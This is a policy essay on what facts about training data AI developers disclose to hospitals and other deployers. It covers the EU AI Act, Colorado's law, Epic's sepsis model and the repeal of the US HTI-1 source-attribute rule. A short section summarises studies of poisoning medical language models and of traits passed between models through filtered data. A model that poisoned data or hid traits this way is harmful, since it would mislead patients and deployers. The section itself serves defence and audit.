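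Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk type and model before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A developer that launched a sepsis tool in July 2028 might not have to give hospitals any description of its data for years. How long would depend partly on whether retraining the tool on new records counted as a significant change. Cooley gives a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

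The amendments could also weaken Article 13 for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where developers of AI in certain regulated products can be released from some duties, including those in Articles 10, 11 and 13, because product law already protects people at least as well. The new provision, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, doesn't allow the overall level of protection to fall. EU medical device law already requires instructions that cover a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks, but it doesn't specifically require them to cover training data. If the Commission considered those instructions equivalent, a hospital could lose its claim to a description of the training data before the duty to provide one had ever applied.

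### Standards and guidance

Technical standards could settle much of what Article 13 leaves open. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, one cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. A standard could state that the instructions for a medical tool should normally include patients' ages, the dates of the records and the definition of each label. A developer that left them out would then have to show that it had met Article 13's requirements some other way.

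No such standard was ready in the spring of 2026. In May, Data Protection Report found that three drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, had reached public enquiry, while most of the others were still in preparation. None of the three deals mainly with data or with instructions for deployers. Work on data was under way by June 2025, when Davenport (2025), the head of a working group at the European standards bodies, presented it in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*.

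The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties start only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. According to Cuatrecasas, the Council and the European Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates. The duty to describe training data "when appropriate" could therefore take effect before there is any standard for deciding when a description is appropriate.

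Official guidance was no further along. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, issued more than three months late, dealt only with which systems are high-risk. Guidance on how to comply was still to follow. Developers can get some help from national bodies. For example, the *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains what to put in the file for the authorities. It is less helpful on the harder question of how much of that file to repeat in the manual.

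### Two other designs

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, is clearer about who receives information. Manufacturers must draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product's software, and keep it in the technical documentation. Authorities can ask to see the list. Manufacturers can choose whether to share it with customers, and if they do, they must state in the instructions where to find it. The law's main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

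A component list can protect customers who never see it, because the manufacturer is responsible for acting on it. When researchers find a security flaw in a widely used component, the manufacturer can look up which of its products contain it and issue a fix. Records of training data could work the same way. If someone found an error in a dataset, a developer with good records would know which of its tools to retrain.

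The comparison with security flaws is weaker for distribution shift. A security flaw is usually a flaw wherever the software runs, so the manufacturer can find and fix it without knowing much about the customer. But a shortage of patients over 80 in the training data matters in a geriatric ward and not in a children's hospital, so the developer can't tell from its own documentation whether the shortage is a problem.

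Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, aimed to prevent discrimination in important decisions such as those about jobs, loans and health care. It would have required developers to give deployers a high-level summary of the type of data used for training, and to describe how they had checked whether their sources were suitable and looked for bias. Deployers would have used this material in their own impact assessments. Developers could have withheld trade secrets.

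The Colorado duty was firmer than Article 13 because it applied whether or not a description was appropriate, and developers couldn't provide input specifications instead. But it didn't guarantee much detail, since "past loan applications and repayment records" might count as a high-level summary of the type of data. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and kept debating its contents, so the 2024 text is useful as a drafting example but not as a guide to what Colorado requires now.

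## Does knowing the training data show where a system will fail?

The EU AI Act and Colorado's original law both assume that a deployer who knows something about the training data can better foresee a system's failures. Many clinicians agree. Most of those interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to compare their own patient with those in a tool's training data, particularly if nobody had tested the tool locally. Medical researchers have tested this idea on real and simulated data and found that some facts about the training data are much more informative than others.

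### One sepsis model at many hospitals

Epic built its first sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Those facts gave a hospital little reason to worry, because the dataset was large, fairly recent and came from more than one place.

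The model nonetheless did badly when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan. The software had calculated scores every 15 minutes for 27,697 adults admitted between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers compared these scores with later evidence of sepsis, which occurred in 7% of the 38,455 hospitalisations. The test put the area under the curve at 63%, well below Epic's own figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

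Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it, and that customers could already see its formula, its inputs and information about its training. Only the label pointed to the problem among the facts about the data that later became public, which also included the number of patients, the dates and the number of health systems.

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the area under the curve ranged from 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 83%. This version used one fixed formula everywhere, so the same description of its training data would have applied to the hospitals with the best and worst results. To predict its own result from that description, a hospital would have had to compare the training data with its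 own patients and know which differences mattered.

The second version makes it possible to look at hospitals whose patients closely match the training data. All four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues had tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on. The researchers then followed 227,091 patient encounters. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

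| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Cases that began in the emergency department | Area under the curve | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 82% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44% | 85% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 72% | 90% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60% | 92% | 20% |

The gap between the best and worst site was 10 percentage points, down from 19 with the first version, which ran silently on the same patients. Local training may explain some of the improvement, but Epic had also changed the label and the type of model, and the study had no site without local training for comparison.

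Unfamiliar patients don't easily explain the remaining gap. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients already have on arrival than those that develop during a long and complicated stay. The two sites made up only of specialist referral centres had the lowest scores. A hospital could therefore have learned more from the share of its own sepsis cases that start after admission than from a table of the patients in the training data.

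One of the model's limits is even less related to that table. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell into that category, so the researchers excluded them. A hospital needs to know about this limit before it relies on the alerts, and it can learn about it from a plain instruction.

Across medicine more broadly, where a tool was developed gives some indication of where it will perform worse. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of tools already in clinical use. In the country or city where they were developed, the tools were right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. Elsewhere, the tools were right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two sets of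 studies covered different tools and diseases, so the change of location can't explain the whole drop. Still, a hospital far from where a tool was developed has good reason to run a trial before assuming that the tool will outperform the hospital's doctors.

### When a group's share of the data matters

Advocates of disclosure often have in mind a table of patients by age, sex and race. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a table can predict. They retrained the last layer of models already trained on a mixed sample, varying one group's share of the new data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points while keeping the total number of examples the same. They did this for chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and handwritten digits, dividing each dataset into groups in several ways.

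For many groups, their share of the retraining data did not affect the model's accuracy on them. The X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether it was retrained only on them or entirely without them. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was retrained without any from that source. In general, differences in how an image was made affected accuracy more than differences in who was in it.

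Alloula and colleagues explain this through the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts each image before giving an answer. If healthy young and healthy old patients produce nearly the same numbers, and so do ill young and ill old patients, then the model can apply what it learns from one group to the other. They prove a limit on how much the mix can matter when the representation is fixed:

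change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Here ε measures how far apart the two groups are in the representation, among cases with the same true answer. It runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that never overlap. If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix can move a group's accuracy by at most two percentage points. For larger values, the limit is too loose to be useful. In the experiment with handwritten digits, ε was 0.17 between digits under and over five, which allows a change of 34 points.

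Measured separation was still a good guide in practice, including when the researchers trained models from scratch, where the effects were up to ten times as large. When they also tried it on two large X-ray models built by others, balancing the data by camera view or type of procedure raised the average group's accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing it by sex or race did very little. A developer can calculate the separation, as can an auditor who has the model and suitable data, but a hospital that has only a table of patients' ages can't.

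The table can even mislead readers about where a system will fail. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, on datasets whose mix of patients they controlled. In one dataset, 5% of the images were of people aged 50 or under and 35% were of people over 80. The models still did best on the younger group and worst on the oldest, the opposite of what a hospital would probably have expected from those percentages. This may be because wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of cancer.

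Performance by sex followed the training mix more closely. Models trained mostly on men did better on men, but the standard model did about equally well on both sexes when 75% or 95% of the patients in its training data were women. Raumanns and colleagues also cite a commercial skin cancer tool that was trained mainly on men and showed no significant gap between the sexes. They suspect this was because its dataset was much larger, with more than 150,000 images. They did not test their own comparisons for statistical significance.

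Research on models that describe chest X-rays found a similar result. White patients were the largest racial group in one of the datasets examined in *FairLLaVA* (2026), but none of the comparison models did best on them. Nearly all did best on Black patients, who had fewer than half as many images.

A simulation by Kumar and Cui (2026), in *Data Representation Bias and Conditional Distribution Shift Drive Predictive Performance Disparities*, helps explain why a group's share of the training data alone is a poor guide to where a system will fail. They created genetic data for 100,000 people from two ancestry groups and trained a model to predict a trait. They separately varied the smaller group's share, from 10% to 50%, and how similar the genes' effects were in the two groups. When the effects were the same, the model predicted the trait almost as well for the smaller group as for the larger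 one, even at a 10% share. The model did worse for the smaller group when that group's share was low and the genes also had different effects in the two groups. How common each genetic variant was in each group mattered little.

For a sepsis tool, this means a shortage of older patients in the training data is dangerous mainly if the same signs mean something different in old age. Older people with serious infections often have no fever, so a model that learned mostly from younger patients might underestimate their risk when their temperature is normal. A geriatrician who saw that 4% of the training patients were over 80 could recognize this risk and ask for the tool's test results in that age group. The percentage helps a reader who already knows how the group differs, which is a real benefit but a narrower one than advocates usually claim.

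More data from a badly served group can help. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, one hospital model performed worst for patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Adding records of such patients from other hospitals improved the model's accuracy for this group, and about 2,000 records would have brought it close to the accuracy for many other groups. But the researchers found the group by searching the test results, and few developers would think to list people with both conditions in a description of their data.

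### Equipment and labels

Facts about how the data was made have a better record of predicting failures. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a tool that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina caught 87% of cases in validation but only 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India. It also cleared as few as 14% of healthy people in those clinics. This was partly because the clinics' cameras, which work without pupil-widening eye drops, took poorer pictures than the ones used in validation. Raumanns and colleagues found that their skin models did worse on two outside datasets, and worst on smartphone photographs from Brazil.

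If the instructions include the type of camera used to take the training pictures, a clinic can check whether its own cameras match without any statistics. If they don't, it can buy a different camera or try the tool on a few dozen patients first. Camera type is unusual among facts about training data because it is both informative and easy to act on.

Labels are informative too, as the first sepsis tool and the cost-prediction tool showed. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) measures how much wrong labels harm a model and how much of that harm a few correct labels can undo. The researchers trained models to classify breast density from mammograms after deliberately mislabelling images from one group, defined by scanner manufacturer. Such a model gives each image a score, and developers usually use a separate set of validation images to choose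 the cut-off between dense and non-dense tissue. When the mislabelled group was the larger one, the model found 89.8% of the dense cases in that group if the validation images were labelled correctly, but 51.8% if they were mislabelled in the same way as the training images.

A developer who used the second cut-off and then measured accuracy against equally bad labels might not notice anything wrong. Someone who inspected a sample of the images could notice the problem, as could a hospital that had its own radiologists label a few hundred mammograms and chose its own cut-off from them. The hospital can judge whether this work is worth doing if the developer discloses, even in one sentence, who assigned the labels and by what rule.

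### Why results by group need care

Test results for a group can also mislead, so they are not a sure replacement if the group's share of the training data is a weak predictor of failure. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which patients will still be using opioids long after surgery. Black patients made up less than 5% of the 24,040 patients in the data, yet the model scored higher for them, with an area under the curve of 93%, compared with 86% for White patients.

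Ladhania and colleagues doubted this result, which would normally reassure a hospital, because Black patients in the United States tend to get worse treatment for pain. They matched each Black patient with one or two White patients of similar age, health and circumstances, and tested the same model on the matched patients. Its score for the White patients rose to 88% or 89%, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. A second model showed a similar pattern, though with fewer patients and less certainty.

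This is probably because the Black patients were a more varied group. The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks people, and a mixture of very healthy and very ill people is easier to rank than a group of similar people. A high score can therefore reflect inequality in the patients' lives. Before the matching, five of the six other measures that Ladhania and colleagues checked also favoured Black patients. The exception was false alarms, as the model wrongly flagged a larger share of the Black patients who did not go on using opioids. Developers who report results by group should include missed cases and false alarms at the recommended threshold, and describe the patients in the test.

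### General-purpose models

Descriptions of training data for general-purpose models are usually much vaguer. "Public web data" covers medical journals, abandoned forums and advertisements for miracle cures. A hospital can't compare that description with its own patients and equipment as it could if the description listed patients' ages or the cameras used.

Testing can find problems that a description of the training data would only hint at. The California Department of Justice describes a Cedars-Sinai study that gave psychiatric cases to leading language models, with and without the patient's race. Two models left out medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case mentioned race, and suggested it when the case didn't. Another recommended guardianship for patients with depression when their race was stated. The researchers attributed this to biased content in the training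 data, but no one could have predicted these particular errors from a data summary. Some narrower facts about a model's data are more useful than a general summary.

A model's **cut-off date** is the date after which its training data contains little or no material. A developer can state it in one line, and an employer using the model to answer questions about employment law can then look up what has changed since that date and check the model's answers on those points. Testing alone is a poor substitute because a tester who doesn't know the date doesn't know which recent changes to test. The date matters less if the system searches current sources before it answers, and a single date can mislead if the developer later added newer material on some subjects.

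**Languages.** A list of the languages in the training data, with rough amounts of text for each, would tell a deployer where to be careful. A company with Greek-speaking staff would learn more by having them grade answers to real questions, since a model can do well in a language with little text by drawing on what it learned in others. The list is most useful to a deployer with no easy way to test the output, such as a clinic that wants to translate discharge notes into a language none of its staff read.

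**Overlap with test questions.** A model may get a misleadingly high score on a test if its training data included the questions and answers. Only the developer, or an auditor with access to the data, can search for copies, and a search for identical text will miss translated or reworded ones. But anyone can write new questions, as Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did in 2024 for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote more than 1,000 problems similar in difficulty to those in a popular school arithmetic test. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well as before. A deployer gets better evidence from private questions drawn from its own work than from a promise in the manual that the developer removed the test from the training data.

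Ordinary tests are much weaker at detecting poisoned training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training dataset with false medical information. The resulting models gave harmful medical answers more often than clean models, but scored just as well on the standard medical tests.

A summary of the sources wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the false articles would have been mixed in with millions of genuine ones from the same websites. An auditor with the text itself could look for medical claims that contradict accepted references, though this would be slow in a dataset of this size. The developer could remove the articles and retrain the model. The hospital's best option is to ask its vendor for a safeguard like the one Alber and colleagues built, which compared a model's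 answers with a database of established medical relationships and caught more than 90% of the harmful content. The hospital can do this without knowing anything about the training data.

**Data from other models.** Chae and colleagues point out that when a firm builds on a model that learned from another, it can't tell whether that model's refusals or outlook come from the earlier one. Even close inspection of the data may not reveal this. In *Subliminal Learning*, also from 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Undesirable traits passed on in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different starting points.

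Nobody reading the numbers would have found any mention of owls, and few testers would think to ask about them. The name of the earlier model would have been more useful than the data. If someone found a serious fault in that model, a deployer that knew of the connection could test its own system for the same fault. Only the developer can reliably disclose this connection, and it can do so in one sentence.

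### The images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than five billion images paired with captions, which a German non-profit collected from the web. Developers used it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. The dataset links to the images rather than storing them, so anyone could examine them.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links in LAION's dataset led to sexual abuse images of children. Thiel started with entries that LAION's software had rated as likely to be unsafe. He sent their links to a service that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, so no researcher had to view or store the images. He also searched for entries similar to the confirmed ones. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected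 cases, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them.

LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected material. The correction did not change models already trained on the old version.

A summary would have accurately described LAION-5B as billions of captioned images from a web crawl, and might have added that its creators had filtered it. Neither fact would have helped anyone find the illegal images, which made up less than one in a million entries. To find them, Thiel needed the individual links and access to image fingerprints that ordinary companies don't have. A deployer couldn't have done this work, and in many countries would have broken the law by trying. The task suits a specialist auditor, or a developer working with one.

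Disclosure became useful once the audit was finished, because a company that knew its image generator had been trained on LAION-5B could ask the developer what it had done about the finding, or switch to another product. If the supplier had said only "public web data", the company could not tell whether the finding applied to its product. Naming the dataset is enough for this purpose, whether in a public summary or a manual.

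### What belongs in the instructions

The instructions should include a fact about the training data if the deployer can compare it with something they know and act on the difference. The division below applies that standard only to the contents of the instructions. A developer might still have to disclose the other facts to an authority.

| Fact about the data | In the instructions? | Evidence that would tell the deployer more |
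|---|---|---|
| What each label measures, who assigned it and when | Yes | A comparison with cases that the deployer's own experts have labelled |
| Equipment, type of site and country | Yes | A local trial |
| Start and end dates | Yes | Questions about what has changed since |
| Languages and rough amounts of text | Yes | Answers graded by fluent speakers |
| Groups missing, or nearly missing, from both training and testing data | Yes, with a warning | Nothing, until someone collects enough cases |
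| Shares of well-represented groups | Only if results by group are unavailable | Missed cases and false alarms for each group |
| Other models that generated or graded the data | Yes, by name | Tests for faults already found in those models |
| Names of large public datasets | Yes, or a link to the public summary | An audit of the dataset |
| Overlap with published tests | No | New questions that the developer has never seen |
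| Checks for poisoned or illegal content | The auditor's conclusion only | Nothing the deployer could safely do itself, apart from screening outputs |

Most of the entries marked "yes" would fit on a single page. They leave out much of what a datasheet contains, including the exact number of records and most of the cleaning steps, because a deployer can rarely connect those facts to a particular failure. The rule for filling in missing values is an exception if the software also applies it in use. The sepsis software, for example, assumed a patient was breathing room air unless someone recorded otherwise, so its manual should tell staff to record any oxygen given.

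Results by patient group can replace patient percentages only where those results exist. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 studies of 252 radiology products on the market. Only 14% of the studies reported performance by sex, age or race, and the proportion had not risen in recent years. A hospital buying a product without these results may have nothing better than a table of who was in the data. A sensible rule would therefore require developers to disclose results by group or, where they have none, the mix of patients and the reason the results are missing.

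## The US rule that put training data in front of hospital staff, and its repeal

The closest thing to a trial of the disclosure duty began in the United States on 1 January 2025, when companies that sell certified record software to hospitals had to start offering users a plain-language description of each predictive tool they supplied, including facts about its training data. In October 2026 the federal office that wrote the rule repealed this part of it. When it proposed the repeal, the office said it had no public evidence that anyone had opened the descriptions. The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

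### Which tools the rule covered

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, launched a certification programme for electronic records in 2010. Developers don't have to join, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes, so for a company like Epic a condition of certification is almost as binding as a law. Nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified software, according to an ONC report cited by the California Department of Justice.

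In January 2024 the office published a rule known as HTI-1, which set new conditions for software that supports clinical decisions. Some of this software follows a published guideline, for example by reminding a doctor that a patient is due a vaccine. HTI-1 required much more of "predictive" software, which learns patterns from data, as Epic's sepsis models do. The rule applied whether or not the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated the tool as a medical device. Craige writes in The Regulatory Review that the office deliberately drafted it that way.

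The duty applied only to developers of certified software, and only for the tools they supplied as part of their products. It probably would not have covered the cost-prediction tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied if a hospital had bought the tool directly from Optum.

### The 31 source attributes

For each predictive tool, HTI-1 required 31 pieces of information, which it called source attributes. They fell into nine groups:

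| Group | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|
| Details and output | Who built the tool, who paid for it and what it produces |
| Purpose | The intended use, patients and users |
| Out-of-scope use | Known risks and limits, and uses to avoid |
| Development and inputs | The training data, and any patient characteristics used as inputs |
| Fairness | Steps taken to make the output fair and reduce bias |
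| External validation | Tests on data from elsewhere, and who ran them |
| Performance | Measures of accuracy and fairness |
| Maintenance | How the developer monitors the tool over time |
| Updates | How often the developer revises and rechecks the tool |

Three of the 31 attributes were directly about training data. The developer had to state its criteria for including or excluding patients, how well the data represented demographic and social groups, and how relevant the data was to the setting where hospitals would use the tool. A fourth attribute covered the use of characteristics such as race, age or social circumstances as inputs.

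These items were stricter than the EU AI Act's requirement to describe training data "when appropriate", because the developer couldn't decide that a description was unnecessary. It could still decide how much to write, though. A developer selling to hundreds of hospitals could hardly compare its training data with each hospital's patients, so it would probably describe the data's relevance only in general terms.

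The list also omitted some of the most useful facts. No item specifically covered how the developer had labelled its cases, what years the records came from or what equipment had produced them. The developer of the first sepsis tool could have completed all three items on training data without mentioning billing codes. A conscientious developer might have mentioned them under the tool's output or its known limits, but those items didn't refer to labels either.

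Developers could show the attributes on the screen, put them behind a few clicks or link to a separate page, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The software also had to let users record and change attributes, so a hospital could add the results of its own tests.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* gives developers a free template. It is based on a label that the institute first published in March 2020 for a model called Sepsis Watch. The health IT office had cited the original label several times in HTI-1, and the institute needed to add only a few fields to cover the new rule.

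### A duty that needed no readers

HTI-1 also required developers to look for and reduce risks to their predictive tools' validity, reliability, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. They had to keep their risk management practices and the source attributes up to date. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the repeal removes both the risk management duty and the requirement for regular reviews.

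A developer that finds and fixes a fault protects patients even if no one at the hospital reads about it. The argument that nobody reads the descriptions therefore doesn't justify dropping the risk management duty, and the office had to rely on other grounds, chiefly the burden on developers. Because the rule imposed both duties together, the effect of disclosure is also harder to isolate. If patient care had improved after January 2025, the cause might have been the risk management rather than the disclosure.

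### The case for repeal

The office proposed the repeal in December 2025 as part of a package called HTI-5. One of the reasons it gave in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, was political. HTI-1 had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, on racial equity and on AI safety, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Trump ordered agencies to review what they had done under the AI order. The office acknowledged that it had first proposed the source attributes in April 2023, more than six months before Biden issued the AI order.

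The office also argued that the rule wasn't working. Developers had told it that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care. It had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or changed an attribute. It also knew of no hospital that had dropped a poor algorithm, or tested one on local data, because of the rule. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the attributes would help people decide whether to use a tool.

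The office had originally used sepsis as an example when forecasting the rule's benefits. It expected hospitals that could see how their tools were built and tested to choose more sensitive models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. By December 2025, the office understood that the benefits it had forecast were "not being realized".

Record software developers also complained that the rule covered them but not the many other technology companies selling similar AI to hospitals. The office agreed that its authority was too limited to treat similar products alike. The California Department of Justice replied that certification affects the whole industry because buyers take it as a mark of trustworthiness, and that the office shouldn't lower its standard to match the least regulated companies. The department also argued that an executive order doesn't excuse an agency from giving good reasons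 for changing a rule.

The developers' complaint has some merit. If a hospital can get a sepsis tool from its record software company or from an independent company, a rule that makes only one of them describe its data puts that company at a disadvantage. Extending the duty to both would remove that disadvantage just as ending it would, but the office didn't have the power to extend it.

### Comments and the final rule

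The public had until 27 February 2026 to comment, according to TechTarget. A blog post on the final rule, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), reports that a large majority of the comments opposed removing the attributes. The American College of Physicians was among the opponents. It argued that wide adoption by the industry was not a good reason to drop certification criteria, because the criteria still act as guardrails (ACP, 2026). NRHA, which represents rural hospitals and clinics, had backed HTI-1 partly because it improved transparency about algorithms. NRHA's support matters because rural hospitals often can't test tools on enough of their own patients, but it doesn't show that those hospitals had used the attributes.

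The office released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it removed only 14 and revised seven. The office kept a revised version of the decision support criterion, without the source attributes or risk management.

As Nonalgorithmic describes it, the office acknowledged the value of transparency but gave three reasons for going ahead:

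- clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care;
- the cost of compliance discouraged investment;
- the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The last reason leaves gaps, because many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. To comply with the discrimination rule, hospitals also need developers to tell them whether a tool uses characteristics such as race or age, and one of the repealed attributes supplied that information.

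The EHR Association (2026), the trade association for record software developers, said it was still evaluating the final rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC predicts that lighter requirements will leave developers more time for their customers' needs and bring more competitors into the market.

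#### The $1.55 billion saving

Headlines put the saving at $1.55 billion, but that is for the whole package, which also removed or revised 20 other criteria. It is also a present value, which converts all future savings into one sum in today's money. Pennic gives the yearly saving as $108.1 million from 2027, continuing forever and discounted at 7% a year. The value of a constant yearly sum that never ends is the sum divided by the discount rate:

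$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

The small difference from the published total is probably due to rounding. Neither figure shows how much developers will save by no longer describing their training data, so neither can be compared with the benefits of that disclosure.

### Nobody counted the readers

The office's best-known argument is that there was no public evidence of anyone opening an attribute. This would be strong evidence of disuse only if use normally left a public trace. Hospitals had no duty to report that a committee had read a description, and few would think to publish it.

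A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that, before looking for evidence, an official thinks it equally likely that many hospitals used the attributes and that hardly any did. Suppose also that if many did, there was only a 20% chance of public evidence by December 2025, and that if hardly any did, there was no chance. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of widespread use from 50% to:

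(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

If the chance of public evidence were 90%, the same silence would lower the probability to about 9%. The office gave no reason to think the real chance was high.

The office could have looked for better evidence. In the same proposal, it cited detailed usage figures for another requirement, which let staff merge medication lists and other records from different hospitals. Test results that developers submit under the certification programme showed that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications. Those results were for 2024, before the source attributes became compulsory, but they show that developers can count how often customers use a feature. The office cited no such count in its reasons for dropping the attributes. Its claim about clinicians' lack of time came from a letter the developers' association had sent in April 2025, less than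 four months after the duty began. The developers had a direct interest in ending the duty, although they may also have known their users well.

A count of clicks would also have needed careful interpretation. Suppose a committee of five reads a description before the hospital switches on a tool that then scores 30,000 patients a year. The log would show five readers and tens of thousands of uses, as if almost everyone had ignored the description, even though those five people might have made the only decision that needed it. If someone had printed the page for the committee, the log might show only one reader.

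### The evidence from the other side

Supporters of the rule didn't produce a count either. The California Department of Justice said its inquiry contradicted the office, because providers had told it that clear and comprehensive information from vendors was important. But the inquiry began in August 2022, more than two years before developers had to supply the attributes. Hospitals reported relying on vendors' assurances. The findings show that hospitals lacked the attributes, but not whether they used them once they had them.

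The findings are also a problem for supporters, because a hospital that removes race from its data without checking the effect, as some in the inquiry apparently did, may not have the staff to study a vendor's description either.

The department's other evidence came from the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. In March 2025 the coalition surveyed its members and received more than 150 responses. About 90% rated transparency about AI as important. Support was particularly high for publicly disclosing a model's limits and risks, and for testing for bias in real use. The respondents had chosen to join a group that promotes responsible AI, and not all of them worked for hospitals. Rating transparency as important also takes less effort than reading 31 attributes. The department quotes no results specifically about training data.

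The department says the coalition later put model cards into use at 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. This trial could have shown what staff did with the cards, but the department doesn't report whether any of the health systems rejected a tool, changed a setting or ran a test after reading one. It treats the trial as a sign of demand, which is fair, since a health system is unlikely to take part in something it considers useless.

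In June 2026, four months before the repeal became final, health officials also reported that the health care sector wanted help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). A hospital could want that help and still find the attributes useless, perhaps because it would prefer someone else to do the evaluation.

### What a year could show

When the office proposed the repeal, developers had been supplying the attributes for less than 12 months. A count could probably have shown by then whether anyone opened them, but it was too early to judge their effect on patients.

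Many tools were already running when the duty began, including the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which dates from 2022. Hospitals would have had little reason to read about such a tool until they next reviewed it. If hospitals review each tool every five years, only about a fifth of tools would have come up for review in the first year. Hospitals would then need time to act on what they read, and researchers would need more time to see whether patients did better. The office's own forecast of savings covered ten years.

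Since 2012, certified software had already been required to show the source behind a piece of clinical advice, such as a citation to a published study. Clinicians don't need training in statistics to use a citation, so if they had ignored citations for over a decade, they would be unlikely to study the makeup of a training dataset. The developers told the office that clinical users lacked the time or background for both kinds of information. The office repealed the older attributes along with the new ones but cited no figures on their use.

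A fair trial could have measured hospitals' decisions, which matter more than clicks, by using the gap in coverage that developers complained about. Many hospitals use some tools from their record software company and others from companies that HTI-1 didn't cover. Researchers could have compared how often the same hospital tested, adjusted or rejected each kind of tool before and after January 2025. If hospitals had started to question the covered tools more often than the others, the attributes would have been a likely cause. The comparison would have been imperfect because hospitals may trust their main supplier more and some independent companies supply model cards voluntarily.

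### The committee and the clinician

Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters on the proposal told the office it had the wrong readers in mind, because the attributes were mainly for a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Craige argues the same. A committee deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alert has weeks and can ask for a trial, while a doctor deciding whether to respond to the alert has minutes and can't retrain the model.

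The office wrote in the Federal Register that in HTI-1 it had assumed the attributes would help both organisations and professionals when they were "deciding whether to implement or use" a tool. It later relied heavily on how clinicians behaved during care, which tests only the part of that assumption about professionals. Its statement about public evidence did mention administrators, but a lack of public evidence is an even weaker guide to what happens in private committee meetings than to what happens on busy wards.

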